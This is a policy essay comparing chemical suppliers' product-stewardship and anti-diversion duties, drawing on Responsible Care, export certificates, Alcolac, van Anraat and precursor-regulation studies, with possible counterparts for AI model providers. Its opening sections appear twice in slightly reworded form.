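# Product stewardship duties for suppliers of dual-use AI: what the chemical industry's record shows

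## What chemical suppliers owe for later use, and the matching roles in AI

Product stewardship is a supplier's responsibility for how others handle and use its product after sale. The chemical industry has worked with the idea for decades because many of its products are dual-use, meaning they have legitimate uses but can also cause serious harm. A fertiliser ingredient can also be used to make a bomb, and an ordinary paint solvent can be used to make illegal drugs. A manufacturer cannot track every drum, but it usually knows more about the hazards than the buyer does, and it can refuse a sale.

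Companies that sell access to capable AI models are in a similar position, because the same model can help one customer repair a program and another break into it. The chemical industry's duties, which may or may not work for these companies, come from three sources: voluntary codes, laws on hazard information, and laws against diversion, which is the movement of a legally made product into illegal use.

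### Three sources of duty

Trade associations write the voluntary codes, and companies accept them when they join. The main one is Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environment programme. Its commitments extend far along the supply chain but are not strict. For instance, the *Responsible Care Management Framework Brochure* (2025) from Cefic, the European industry association, includes among its principles help and advice for everyone who manages or uses chemicals along the product chain.

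Hazard-information law is narrower, and it binds everyone who sells a hazardous chemical. The supplier must send the buyer a safety data sheet, the standard document on a chemical's hazards and how to handle it. In the United States, the federal workplace safety agency's Hazard Communication Standard imposes this duty. Suppliers originally wrote the sheets for manufacturing workers, according to papers from the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Executive Committee Meeting* (1992), and a later federal law gave firefighters, local emergency planners and the public access to them. Hazard-information law does not require the supplier to assess the buyer.

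Under anti-diversion law, governments require suppliers of listed chemicals that can go into drugs, explosives or chemical weapons to take some or all of a further set of steps. One is customer vetting, which means checking a buyer's identity, legitimacy and purpose before supply (banks call this know-your-customer, or KYC). The supplier may also need an end-use declaration, the buyer's signed statement of what the product is for and who will use it. If an order looks like diversion, the supplier may have to send the authorities a suspicious-transaction report.

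The two bodies of law address different kinds of buyers. A data sheet helps a buyer who wants to work safely and lacks information, but it does nothing to stop one who is lying and might even help them. Responsible Care mostly addresses the first kind of buyer, though its newer texts also touch on the second.

### How Responsible Care began

In the early 1980s Dow Canada measured public opinion around its plants, according to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004). People who lived within six kilometres held specific views about Dow, while people farther away judged it by what they thought of the chemical industry as a whole. Good conduct at its own plants therefore did very little for Dow's reputation, and the company needed its competitors to behave well too.

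In 1979 the Canadian trade association wrote a non-binding, one-page policy statement. A dozen members signed it in 1983. Several others balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement as the standard of due diligence after an accident. In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. More than 500,000 people were exposed and an estimated 8,000 died within two weeks, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *History of Responsible Care Canada*. The association's board voted unanimously at a special meeting to make the commitment mandatory. By then 96 per cent of members had signed, so the vote mattered mainly for the holdouts and later joiners. The association dates the programme's launch to 1985.

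The American industry had the same trouble with its reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and the unfavourable share rose from 40 to 58 per cent, according to figures that King and Lenox cite in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. King and Lenox put the start of the US programme in October 1989, but the minutes in the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Board of Directors Agenda* (1988) record a unanimous vote for it on 13 September 1988, so the directors cannot have seen the last part of this decline. However, Moffet and colleagues note that in a mid-1987 survey, the association's members had already ranked public perception as their first or second problem.

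The proposal came from the board's Public Perception Committee and made participation an obligation of membership. Its terms were fairly modest. A senior executive of each company had to sign a set of guiding principles, tell employees about the commitment, and instruct managers to make good-faith efforts to carry out the codes that would follow. In an extreme case, the board could remove a company that consistently ignored the principles. How much any of this changed what companies did is disputed, as is how much the industry was motivated by the hope of heading off regulation.

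The agenda of that meeting also shows how the different duties developed separately but at the same time. The day before the vote, the directors heard separate reports on a pending federal bill about chemical diversion and on negotiations for a treaty to ban chemical weapons. The Responsible Care proposal dealt with neither subject.

### The Product Stewardship Code

The US association went on to write six codes. Five deal with how a company runs its plants, moves its goods, protects its workers and talks to its neighbours. The other, the Product Stewardship Code, covers the product itself. The executive committee approved it in March 1992 and sent it to the board. The final text, in the Chemical Manufacturers' Association's *Responsible Care* code book, has twelve practices. The first three concern leadership, accountability and resources, and the substantive practices start with the fourth.

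Practices 4 and 5 require a supplier to keep information on each product's health, safety and environmental hazards and on "reasonably foreseeable exposures", and to use both to work out the product's risk. A question-and-answer paper issued with the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Draft Product Stewardship Code of Management Practices* (1991) defines a hazard as the potential to cause harm, exposure as contact with the substance, and risk as the probability that exposure will lead to harm. On these definitions, a company cannot know a product's risk from laboratory data alone, because exposure depends on what customers do, so the supplier has to look beyond its own operations.

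The drafters treated misuse as part of the same inquiry. In a booklet for members, they listed a product's "potential misuse" among the things a company could learn about through customer surveys, technical visits and the observations of sales staff. Under Practice 8, the company trains its employees in known uses of the product, encourages them to report new uses, misuses and adverse effects, and uses their reports to update its risk assessment. The drafters singled out field sales staff, who are well placed to notice when a customer is doing something unexpected.

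Under practice 12, a supplier must give health, safety and environmental information to its direct customers and work with them so that they pass on what is appropriate to users further down the supply chain. Data sheets and labels are the minimum, and the supplier may add bulletins, videos, workshops or site visits, depending on the risk. If a customer or distributor reformulates the product, the original information may no longer apply, and whoever made the change is expected to issue new information.

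The rule for customers who handle a product badly took several attempts to settle. Under the November 1991 draft, a company that found improper practices "will take corrective measures" and "may decide" to stop doing business with customers who refused to improve. The February 1992 version, which went to the Chemical Manufacturers Association's executive committee, softened the first step and strengthened the last. The company first works with the customer to improve the practices. If it sees no improvement in its "independent judgment", it "should take further measures", up to and including ending sales. The final code keeps this wording.

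A supplier does not have to stop selling. Ending sales is the most it should consider, and the company alone decides whether that step is warranted. I think the duty still has some force, since a member that found bad practice and did nothing would breach the text. But a company that kept advising a careless customer for years could plausibly claim to be complying.

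## What chemical suppliers owe for later use, and the matching roles in AI

Product stewardship is a supplier's responsibility for how others handle and use its product after sale. The chemical industry has worked with the idea for decades, because many of its products are dual-use, meaning useful for legitimate work and for causing serious harm. A fertiliser ingredient can also be used to make a bomb, and a paint solvent can be used to make illegal drugs. The manufacturer cannot track every drum it sells, but it usually knows more about the hazards than the buyer does, and it can refuse a sale.

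Companies that sell access to capable AI models are in a similar position to chemical suppliers, because the same model can help one customer repair a program and another break into it. Chemical suppliers' duties, which might also work for these companies, come from voluntary codes, laws on hazard information, and laws against diversion, which is the movement of a legally made product into illegal use.

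### Three sources of duty

Trade associations write the voluntary codes, and companies accept them when they join an association. The main code is Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environment programme. Its commitments extend far along the supply chain but are not strict. For instance, the *Responsible Care Management Framework Brochure* (2025) from Cefic, the European industry association, includes among its principles help and advice for everyone who manages or uses chemicals along the product chain.

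Hazard-information law is narrower, and it binds suppliers whether or not they belong to an association. The supplier of a hazardous chemical must send the buyer a safety data sheet, the standard document on a chemical's hazards and how to handle it, but does not have to assess the buyer. In the United States, the federal workplace safety agency's Hazard Communication Standard requires these sheets. They were at first meant for manufacturing workers, according to papers from the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Executive Committee Meeting* (1992), and a later federal law made them available to firefighters, local emergency planners and the public.

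Anti-diversion laws require suppliers of certain chemicals that can go into drugs, explosives or chemical weapons to take some or all of three steps. The first is customer vetting, which means checking a buyer's identity, legitimacy and purpose before supply (banks call it know-your-customer, or KYC). The second is obtaining an end-use declaration, the buyer's signed statement of what the product is for and who will use it. The third is filing a suspicious-transaction report, which notifies the authorities of an order that looks like diversion.

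The two bodies of law suit different kinds of buyer. A data sheet helps a buyer who wants to work safely and lacks information, but it does nothing about one who is lying. Responsible Care deals mostly with the first kind, though its newer texts also touch on the second.

### How Responsible Care began

*Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes how Dow Canada measured public opinion around its plants in the early 1980s. People who lived within six kilometres held specific views about Dow, while people farther away judged it by what they thought of the chemical industry as a whole. Good conduct at its own plants therefore did very little for Dow's reputation beyond that distance, so the company needed its competitors to behave well too.

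The Canadian trade association wrote a non-binding, one-page policy statement in 1979. A dozen members signed it in 1983. Several others balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement as the standard of due diligence after an accident. In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. It reached more than 500,000 people and killed an estimated 8,000 within two weeks, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *History of Responsible Care Canada*. The association's board voted unanimously at a special meeting to make the commitment mandatory. By then 96 per cent of members had signed, so the vote mattered mainly for the holdouts and for later joiners. The association dates the launch of Responsible Care to 1985.

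The American industry had the same trouble with its reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent and unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 per cent, according to figures that King and Lenox cite in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They date the start of the US programme to October 1989, but the minutes in the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Board of Directors Agenda* (1988) record a unanimous vote for it on 13 September 1988, so the directors cannot have seen the full decline. They hardly needed to, because the association's members had already named public perception as their first or second problem in a mid-1987 survey, as Moffet and colleagues note.

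The proposal came from the board's Public Perception Committee. It required member companies to participate, but the terms were fairly modest. A senior executive of each company had to sign a set of guiding principles, tell employees about the commitment, and instruct managers to make good-faith efforts to carry out the codes that would follow. In an extreme case, the board could remove a company that consistently ignored the principles. How much this changed what companies did is disputed, as is how much the industry was motivated by the hope of preventing regulation.

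The day before the vote, the same directors heard reports on pending federal legislation about chemical diversion and on negotiations for a treaty to ban chemical weapons. These were separate items on the agenda. The first codes planned for Responsible Care covered air quality, transport, waste, plant operations and relations with local communities.

### The Product Stewardship Code

The Product Stewardship Code is the only one of the US association's eventual six codes that is about products rather than processes. The executive committee approved it in March 1992 and sent it to the board. The final text, in the Chemical Manufacturers' Association's *Responsible Care* code book, has twelve practices. The first three concern leadership, accountability and resources, and the duties toward the outside world start with the fourth.

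Practices 4 and 5 require a supplier to keep information on the health, safety and environmental hazards of its products and on "reasonably foreseeable exposures", and to use both to work out each product's risk. A question-and-answer paper issued with the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Draft Product Stewardship Code of Management Practices* (1991) defines a hazard as the potential to cause harm, exposure as contact with the substance, and risk as the probability that exposure will lead to harm. By these definitions, a company cannot know a product's risk from laboratory data alone, because exposure depends on what customers do.

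The same inquiry covers misuse. In a booklet for members, the drafters suggested that a company could learn about a product's potential misuse from customer surveys, technical visits and the observations of sales staff. Practice 8 makes this routine. The company trains its employees in known uses of the product, encourages them to report new uses, misuses and adverse effects, and uses what they report to update the risk assessment. The drafters singled out field sales staff, who are well placed to notice when a customer is doing something unexpected.

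Practice 12 requires a supplier to give its direct customers health, safety and environmental information, and to work with them so that they pass on what is appropriate to users further down the supply chain. Depending on the risk, a company may add bulletins, workshops or site visits to its data sheets and labels. If a customer or distributor changes the product, the original information may no longer apply, and the drafters expected whoever made the change to issue new information.

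The February 1992 draft of the code softened the first step a company should take when a customer handles its product badly, and made the last step firmer. Under the November 1991 draft, a company that found improper practices "will take corrective measures" and "may decide" to stop doing business with customers who refused to improve. Under the February version, which went to the Chemical Manufacturers Association's executive committee, the company first works with the customer to improve those practices. If in its "independent judgment" it sees no improvement, it "should take further measures", up to and including ending sales. The final code keeps this wording.

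So a supplier does not have to stop selling. Ending sales is the strongest step expected of it, and the company alone decides whether that step is needed. A member that found bad practice and did nothing would breach the text, but one that kept advising a careless customer for years could plausibly claim to comply.

The code is also vague about how far down the supply chain a supplier's duty extends. The drafters wanted it to cover as much of the chain as necessary to help prevent misuse, but they placed the main responsibility on the next party in the chain, which should practise stewardship toward its own customers. A supplier has to select its distributors with care and review them periodically. It has no such duty to review ordinary customers, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association told members that the code did not require customer audits. The drafters thought that monitoring every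 customer was neither practical nor constructive.

None of the twelve practices requires a supplier to verify who a buyer is, obtain an end-use declaration or report a suspicious order. One of the guiding principles does commit members to report promptly to officials, but only about chemical hazards. "Improper practices" in this code means bad handling, use, recycling or disposal, so the term would not cover a thief or bomb-maker with good laboratory technique.

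### What the codes ask now

The US association is now the American Chemistry Council. Quality Digest reports that from 2002 it moved away from self-assessment against the six codes and toward certification. In third-party certification, an outside body audits a company to confirm that it follows a code. Members must now undergo third-party audits, according to the council's *Responsible Care Overview*.

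The American Chemistry Council's *Product Safety Code* is mandatory for all members and has eleven practices. It still covers much of what the 1992 text did, including risk characterisation across a product's life and reassessment when new information arrives. The council's one-page summary covers customers briefly: companies must understand their value chain (everyone from their own suppliers to the final users), set up ways to share information within it, and take corrective action "when appropriate". These requirements leave about as much to the company's judgment as the 1992 text did.

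Canadian members have taken on more duties. The Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care Commitments* (December 2025) requires a company to supply data sheets or other important hazard information before the first delivery, and to require the parties it deals with to pass the information on to everyone in their own chains who handles the product. The company also sets criteria for choosing and keeping business partners, assesses those partners at planned intervals, and acts on shortcomings, if necessary by ending the relationship. Any employee who sees a risk in a sale can trigger a review that may stop such sales.

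Several of the Canadian items deal with bad intent, which the 1992 US code did not cover. Security planning must include awareness of potential misuse along the whole chain. Each company needs a programme against malicious acts, and the threats to consider include diversion for illicit uses. Companies must also exercise "reasonable care" to assess and prevent resale of their products for illegitimate purposes by customers, distributors and resellers. This duty extends at least one step past the direct buyer.

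The Canadian text also comes closest to an obligation to stop. Under it, business relations "will not occur" if a company cannot conduct them in line with the stewardship code. However, the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada describes its codes as deliberately open to interpretation and subjects every standard to a basic test of reasonableness, so a good deal again depends on the company's own interpretation.

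### Who sees what in the AI supply chain

Suppose a firm sells an assistant for software engineers that is built on another company's model. The company that develops the model and sells access to it is the provider. The firm is an integrator, a business that builds a provider's model into its own product and serves its own users. The engineer who uses the product is the end user. The integrator's software sends requests to the model, which the provider runs, through an interface called an API.

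When the engineer types a question, the integrator can see the account it came from, the payment details and the earlier conversation. The integrator's software adds instructions and sends the whole text to the provider through the API. The provider produces the answer and can in principle examine both the text and the answer. It knows which integrator sent the request, but normally not which person typed it. However, it can compare traffic from all its customers and spot a pattern that no single integrator would notice.

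A cloud platform often sits between the model provider and the end user. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer other companies' models alongside their own computing services. The platform then holds the contract and the billing records, but only the end user knows what the model's answers are for. How much of the text reaches the provider depends on its terms with the platform.

The developer of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, cannot see how the model is used after the download. A chemical maker is in roughly the same position once a drum has left its site. A provider that runs its own model has more control, because it supplies the product with each request and can stop at any moment. However, it may know less about the customer than a chemical maker does. A chemical order has a quantity, a delivery address and usually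 a recognisable trade behind it, while a single API request may come with none of these.

Integrators can also change the model they sell by training it further or connecting it to other software. The provider's safety information about the original model may then no longer apply. The chemical drafters faced the same problem with distributors who reformulate products.

### Dual-use capability

A dual-use capability is something a model can do that is useful for both legitimate work and serious harm. The standard example in cybersecurity is finding flaws in software, which a program's owner does to repair them and an intruder does to break in. The search is the same for both, so it may not be possible to tell from the request alone which of them is asking.

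Troubleshooting laboratory work is an example from biology. Advice on a failed experiment with a virus could speed up vaccine research, but it could also help someone make a weapon. This capability is harder to measure, because advice that looks right on a screen may not work when the person who asked for it tries it in a laboratory.

Two leading AI providers, OpenAI and Anthropic, assess new models for both kinds of capability, as does the UK government's AI Security Institute. A provider that finds a capability too risky for general release can still offer it to vetted customers through a trusted-access programme.

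### The duties side by side

| Chemical duty | Where it comes from | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Work out hazards and foreseeable exposures, and reassess on new information | Voluntary codes | Test models for dangerous capabilities and likely misuse, before and after release |
| Supply a safety data sheet and see that it travels down the chain | Hazard-information law; voluntary codes | Give integrators documentation of a model's risks and limits, to pass on to their users |
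| Vet customers and obtain end-use declarations | Anti-diversion law | Check API customers and their stated purpose; run trusted-access programmes |
| Select and review distributors | Voluntary codes | Set safety conditions for cloud platforms and integrators, and review them |
| Take reasonable care against resale for illegitimate purposes | Canadian code | Restrict and detect the resale of model access |
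| Collect reports of new uses and misuses | Voluntary codes | Monitor use, and take incident reports from integrators |
| Report suspicious orders to the authorities | Anti-diversion law | Report accounts whose requests point to serious harm |
| Correct bad practice, up to ending sales | Voluntary codes | Warn, restrict or cut off an integrator or end user |
| Undergo third-party audits | Voluntary codes | Have an outside body audit providers and integrators |

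## Checking buyers before a chemical is sold

Anti-diversion rules for chemical weapons, explosives and drugs differ mainly in who vouches for the buyer. A foreign government or a licensing authority may do so, but sometimes the seller has only the buyer's own word.

### Chemical weapons: a certificate from the buyer's government

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and restricts trade in the chemicals that go into them. It sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with stricter rules for riskier chemicals, according to *Controlled Chemicals* by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have served as weapons or easily could, and that have few if any peaceful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities.

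An exporter checks whether its product is on the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, then whether the destination country is a member. Schedule 1 chemicals may go only to member countries, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. The same has applied to Schedule 2 chemicals since the end of April 2000, according to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. Schedule 3 chemicals may still go to a non-member, but only with an end-use certificate.

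Under the treaty text, which Acts Online reproduces, the certificate must state the types and quantities of the chemicals, what they are for, and the names and addresses of the end users. It must also include a promise that the chemicals will serve only purposes the treaty allows and will not be transferred onward.

Under US rules, the importing country's government must issue this certificate, so a buyer cannot write its own. The exporter has to get it from the consignee (the party that receives the goods), according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The US Department of Commerce's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that the exporter also sends the department a copy. The exporter may also need an export licence. The foreign government can therefore stop a sale by withholding the certificate, the US government can stop it by refusing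 a licence, and the exporter can always decline the order.

Some authorities accept weaker paperwork. *End-User Statements for Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 3 Chemicals*, from Kosovo's Ministry of Industry, Entrepreneurship and Trade, allows the end user to provide a signed statement on its own letterhead. The ministry still decides whether to grant the export licence, but the statement contains only the buyer's own assurances.

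Nearly every country has joined the treaty, so few sales need the certificate. For Schedule 3 trade between members, the treaty mainly requires governments to report yearly totals of imports and exports. According to Service public de Wallonie's *Schedule 3 products*, these totals are required only from 500 kilograms per product and country, and not for mixtures containing 30 per cent or less of the chemical. The totals can reveal a mismatch between what one country sent and what another received, but only after the sale. Most vetting of individual buyers therefore happens under each country's own export controls.

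### Explosives: a licence or a business reason

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers sales within the EU of explosives precursors, which are ingredients that can go into home-made explosives. Article 5 bans the supply of restricted precursors to the general public, but a member country can make exceptions for some of them by licensing individuals. Before issuing a licence, the authority considers why the applicant needs the substance, whether something less dangerous would do, how the applicant plans to store it, and whether they have a criminal record.

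A shop that sells to a licence-holder checks the buyer's proof of identity and licence at every sale, according to *SCP Regulation 2019 1148 Additional Guidance on Article 8* (2024) from Fecc, the European association of chemical distributors. The shop also records on the licence how much it sold. It does not have to judge whether the buyer should have the substance, because the authority has already done that with information the shop could not get.

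Business customers need no licence, so the seller has to decide whether to sell to them. For each transaction, the seller asks for proof of identity from the customer's representative and details of the customer's trade, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law. The customer also gives an address, a tax or company registration number if it has one, and the intended use. Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 provides a model customer's statement that covers all of this. A seller can skip the questions if it verified the same customer within the past year and the new order does not differ significantly from earlier ones.

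The seller then checks whether the intended use fits the customer's trade. If the seller has reasonable grounds for doubt, it may refuse the sale and must report the attempted purchase to the authorities.

A seller can look up a buyer's company number in a public register, but the only evidence of the intended use may be the form itself. A Council negotiating paper on the Austrian Parliament's website describes a compromise that added this model statement and was meant to reduce sellers' administrative burden while still allowing them to detect suspicious use. A standard form makes checking quicker, but it also makes it easier to file the answers without thinking about them.

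### Drugs: does the business exist?

The UN's 1988 convention against drug trafficking works mostly through governments. Article 12 requires them to monitor trade in listed chemicals and to make exporters name themselves, the importer and the consignee on the shipping documents. An importing country can ask for notice before each shipment of a chemical on the more tightly controlled of the convention's two lists. Its officials can then check whether the importer exists and plausibly needs that amount, and can object if not.

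US law puts more of the work on the seller. A company that sells a listed chemical above a set quantity must identify the other party and keep a record of the sale. It must also verify that a new business customer exists. The federal rules suggest fairly basic methods, such as checking a telephone directory, a credit bureau or the local chamber of commerce. If the customer has registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the seller can check the registration instead. The seller must also confirm that a customer's new representative acts for the firm. The DEA can suspend an import or export if it thinks the chemical may be diverted to illegal use.

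These steps show that a business is real, which is much easier to establish than whether it needs the chemical.

Pharmacies apply a simpler test to pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold medicines that is also used to make methamphetamine. A 2005 federal law moved these medicines behind the counter, required buyers to show identification and limited each buyer to nine grams a month, according to *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*. At least a dozen states also made pharmacies record buyers' details. The pharmacist only has to refuse sales above the limit, without judging the buyer's intentions. Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a doctor's prescription.

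### Alcolac and the shell company

Alcolac, a chemical manufacturer in Baltimore, began selling thiodiglycol in the early 1980s. Textile dyers and ink makers use it as a solvent, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas, which Iraq was using against Iran and later used against Kurds in northern Iraq. Kurdish victims and their relatives sued the company. *Aziz v. Alcolac* (2011), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, sets out their allegations, which the judges assumed were true for the appeal.

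On this account, Alcolac had known since 1982 that its product could be used to make mustard gas, and Customs Service and State Department officials had specifically warned it about export restrictions. In late 1987 it still filled an order for 120 tons from Colimex, a German company. The order was about ten times larger than any Alcolac had received before, and the chemical went on to Iran through Singapore. JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast*, a news agency report from the time, gives a different outcome for a 120-ton shipment, in which customs officers intercepted the chemical, replaced it with water and then followed the cargo.

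In late 1987 and early 1988, Alcolac also delivered over a million pounds of thiodiglycol to NuKraft Mercantile, a Brooklyn company with which it had never done business. The plaintiffs alleged that Alcolac knew NuKraft was a shell company, created to buy the chemical and ship it through Europe to another destination. NuKraft planned to order another three to six million pounds a year. JTA reported that the documents indicated customers in Western Europe, but that three of the four shipments went to Jordan and officials believed Iraq was the real destination. According to the appeal court, all four shipments reached Iraq.

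If the allegations are right, Alcolac could have seen the problem without investigating anyone, because one buyer had placed an unusually large order, another had no apparent use for the product, and two government departments had told the company to be careful. JTA also reported that vague wording about destinations in Alcolac's records had drawn the investigators' attention. A certificate naming a factory in Western Europe would have proved little unless someone had contacted the factory.

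Alcolac pleaded guilty in February 1989 to one export violation over the Colimex order. The Kurdish plaintiffs lost their case. The court held that, under the statute covering the foreign victims, a company is liable for aiding a violation of international law only if it acts with the purpose of helping, so knowing the chemical's likely use was not enough.

### The trader who knew

In 1989 US authorities also charged Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman whom JTA described as both NuKraft's European representative and its customer. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he bought more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan from 1984 to 1988 and supplied it to Iraq through companies in several countries. Other suppliers had pulled out as international pressure grew, and after 1984 he was Iraq's only source of the chemical.

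The Dutch appeal court found that van Anraat knew his deliveries were being used to make mustard gas, that Iraq had already used the gas, and that it would do so again, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. Making him responsible for vetting Iraq would therefore have achieved nothing. The manufacturers who sold to his companies could have stopped him, but only if they had asked who would end up using such large amounts.

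A court in The Hague convicted Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in December 2005, about 17 years after his last deliveries. The appeal court raised his sentence from 15 to 17 years, and the Supreme Court cut it by six months because he had waited so long for trial, according to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009).

The appeal judges assumed that van Anraat had acted only for profit and did not sympathise with the regime's aims. That would probably have protected him from liability under the American court's purpose test, but in the Netherlands his awareness of the likely use was enough to convict him. The judges also wanted to warn other traders that without "increased vigilance" they could become involved in the most serious crimes.

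### The Belgian shipments to Syria

The Belgian case happened under much stricter rules. Isopropanol is a common solvent and cleaning fluid that can also be used to make the nerve agent sarin. The EU restricted its export to Syria in July 2013, according to WorldECR's *Belgian companies prosecuted for unlicensed chemical exports to Syria* (2018). From May 2014 to December 2016, three Belgian firms shipped it there without the necessary licence, along with other solvents. Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) identifies them as the chemical wholesaler AAE Chemie Trading, the administrative services provider Anex Customs, and Danmar Logistics.

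Reports disagree about the quantity of chemicals exported to Syria. The court summons listed 96 tonnes, according to RNZ (2018). The New Arab's *Belgian firms face prosecution over chemical exports Syria* reported that the Belgian weekly *Knack* counted 168 tonnes, including deliveries to Lebanon.

The Belgian firms said they had not known that they needed licences. They told reporters that they had exported chemicals to Syria without licences for more than a decade, and alleged that customs officials knew about the exports, according to The Daily Beast's *Belgian Firms Sent 96 Tons of Sarin Precursor to Syria*. AAE Chemie also said it had traded with private partners in Syria for 20 years, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Belgian firms prosecuted over Syria chemical exports*.

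Even if the firms were telling the truth, they could easily have found out about the rule. It was about ten months old when the shipments began, and one of the three firms specialised in customs work. A 20-year relationship is some evidence that a partner pays its bills and runs a real business, but it does not show who receives the product next, and a civil war had begun since this relationship started.

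The missing licence application mattered because an official would have examined the end user when reviewing it. Customs had little other information. The New Arab reported that, according to the finance ministry, the companies had not listed isopropanol on the shipping documents, and prosecutors charged them with making a false customs declaration. Customs noticed the exports only when the chemicals were already in Syria, according to VRT NWS's *Flemish companies exported chemicals to Syria*. The Chemical Weapons Convention's certificate would not have helped either, because isopropanol is not on the treaty's schedules and Syria had joined the treaty in 2013.

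An Antwerp court convicted all three firms in February 2019. It fined them about €920,000 in total but suspended all except €200,000, and it gave one manager a four-month suspended sentence and another a 12-month prison sentence, according to Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019).

Customs may have missed other exports too. In the same year, three campaign groups told the Belgian and German authorities about a separate 2014 shipment to Syria of chemicals that can be used in both medicines and weapons. Customs in both countries replied that they had not known about it, according to TRIAL International's *German and Belgian prosecutors urged to shed light on exports* (2019).

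### Does restricting supply reduce harm?

Vetting that stops a buyer may not prevent any harm, because the buyer might find another source. The best evidence on this comes from methamphetamine, because its makers depend on legally manufactured ingredients and hospitals record at least some of the harm. However, the studies measure the effect of restricting supply by any means, including closing suppliers, seizing shipments and checking buyers.

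In mid-1995 US authorities shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors for the nation's methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the drug market before and after the shutdown. They used data from California, according to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, admissions to drug treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

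Most of the effect was temporary. The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months.

A before-and-after comparison can mistake the effect of some other event for that of the policy. That seems unlikely here, since few other events would make a drug much more expensive and much weaker at the same time. However, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) found no increase in 1995 in a government price series. Quarterly averages could hide part of a four-month spike, but a tripling of the price should probably have shown up.

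Reuter and Caulkins were commenting on a study of four federal precursor regulations by James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu, also from 2003. Cunningham and Liu found that hospital admissions in three western states fell sharply after the rules of 1989, 1995 and 1997, but not after the fourth rule. Reuter and Caulkins were not surprised that the fourth rule had no such effect, because they thought it was badly targeted. They then checked the three apparent successes against other data.

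| Year of rule | Methamphetamine-related hospital admissions, western states | Emergency-department mentions of methamphetamine, national | Emergency-department mentions of other drugs, national | Methamphetamine price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | −35% (California only) | −40% | −25% | Rose from $219 to $250 per pure gram over nine months |
| 1995 | −48% to −71% | −31% | +6% | No rise |
| 1997 | −38% to −61% | −33% | +4% | Rose by barely 10% for one quarter |

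The 1989 result is the hardest to interpret. The US and Colombian governments were cracking down on cocaine at about the same time, and mentions of heroin and marijuana also fell, though nobody has fully explained why. The 1995 result has more support. Among men arrested in San Diego, for instance, the share who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41 per cent in 1994 to 29 per cent in 1996. After the 1997 rule, only one of five western cities, San Diego, saw a decline.

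Cunningham and Liu also found that the effects almost disappeared within six to 24 months. Reuter and Caulkins argued that the total harm avoided matters more than the size of the initial drop. A regulation continues to burden legitimate sellers and patients after illicit drug makers have adapted to it, so a rule can look very good in its first year and still not be worth keeping.

Some evidence suggests that rules on precursor chemicals most benefit people who have not used methamphetamine for long. Cunningham and Liu (2008), in *Impact of methamphetamine precursor chemical legislation*, found that demand for methamphetamine treatment fell after such rules, with larger declines among people entering treatment for the first time. Admissions for cocaine, heroin and alcohol generally did not change, which makes a broader trend in drug treatment a less likely explanation.

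Checks on cold medicine in pharmacies had less effect. States introduced laws requiring these checks at different times, which allowed Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, to compare states with and without them. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by an estimated 36 per cent, but the researchers found no evidence that people consumed less of the drug. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (a different Cunningham) studied prescription-only laws and similarly found fewer small laboratories but no effect on price. They suggested that production may have moved out of state.

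Reducing the number of home laboratories is still worthwhile, because they catch fire and poison the people who live in them. But supply from elsewhere seems to have replaced what they made. National methamphetamine use fell for a few years after the retail limits of 2004 to 2006, then rose by 195 per cent between 2010 and 2018, according to *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*.

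The Czech experience was worse in one respect, because organised and foreign groups became more involved in the methamphetamine market after the government regulated precursors. Small producers had dominated the market before then. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* reports no clear improvement in non-fatal poisonings.

### When vetting works

The number of suppliers probably explains much of the difference between the 1995 result and the pharmacy laws. Nine factories made the world's ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. In the 18 months to the end of 1995, the DEA and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine on its way to drug cartels. A few officials can learn the normal customers of nine factories but not those of every pharmacy in the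 country, and a buyer refused by one pharmacy can try another.

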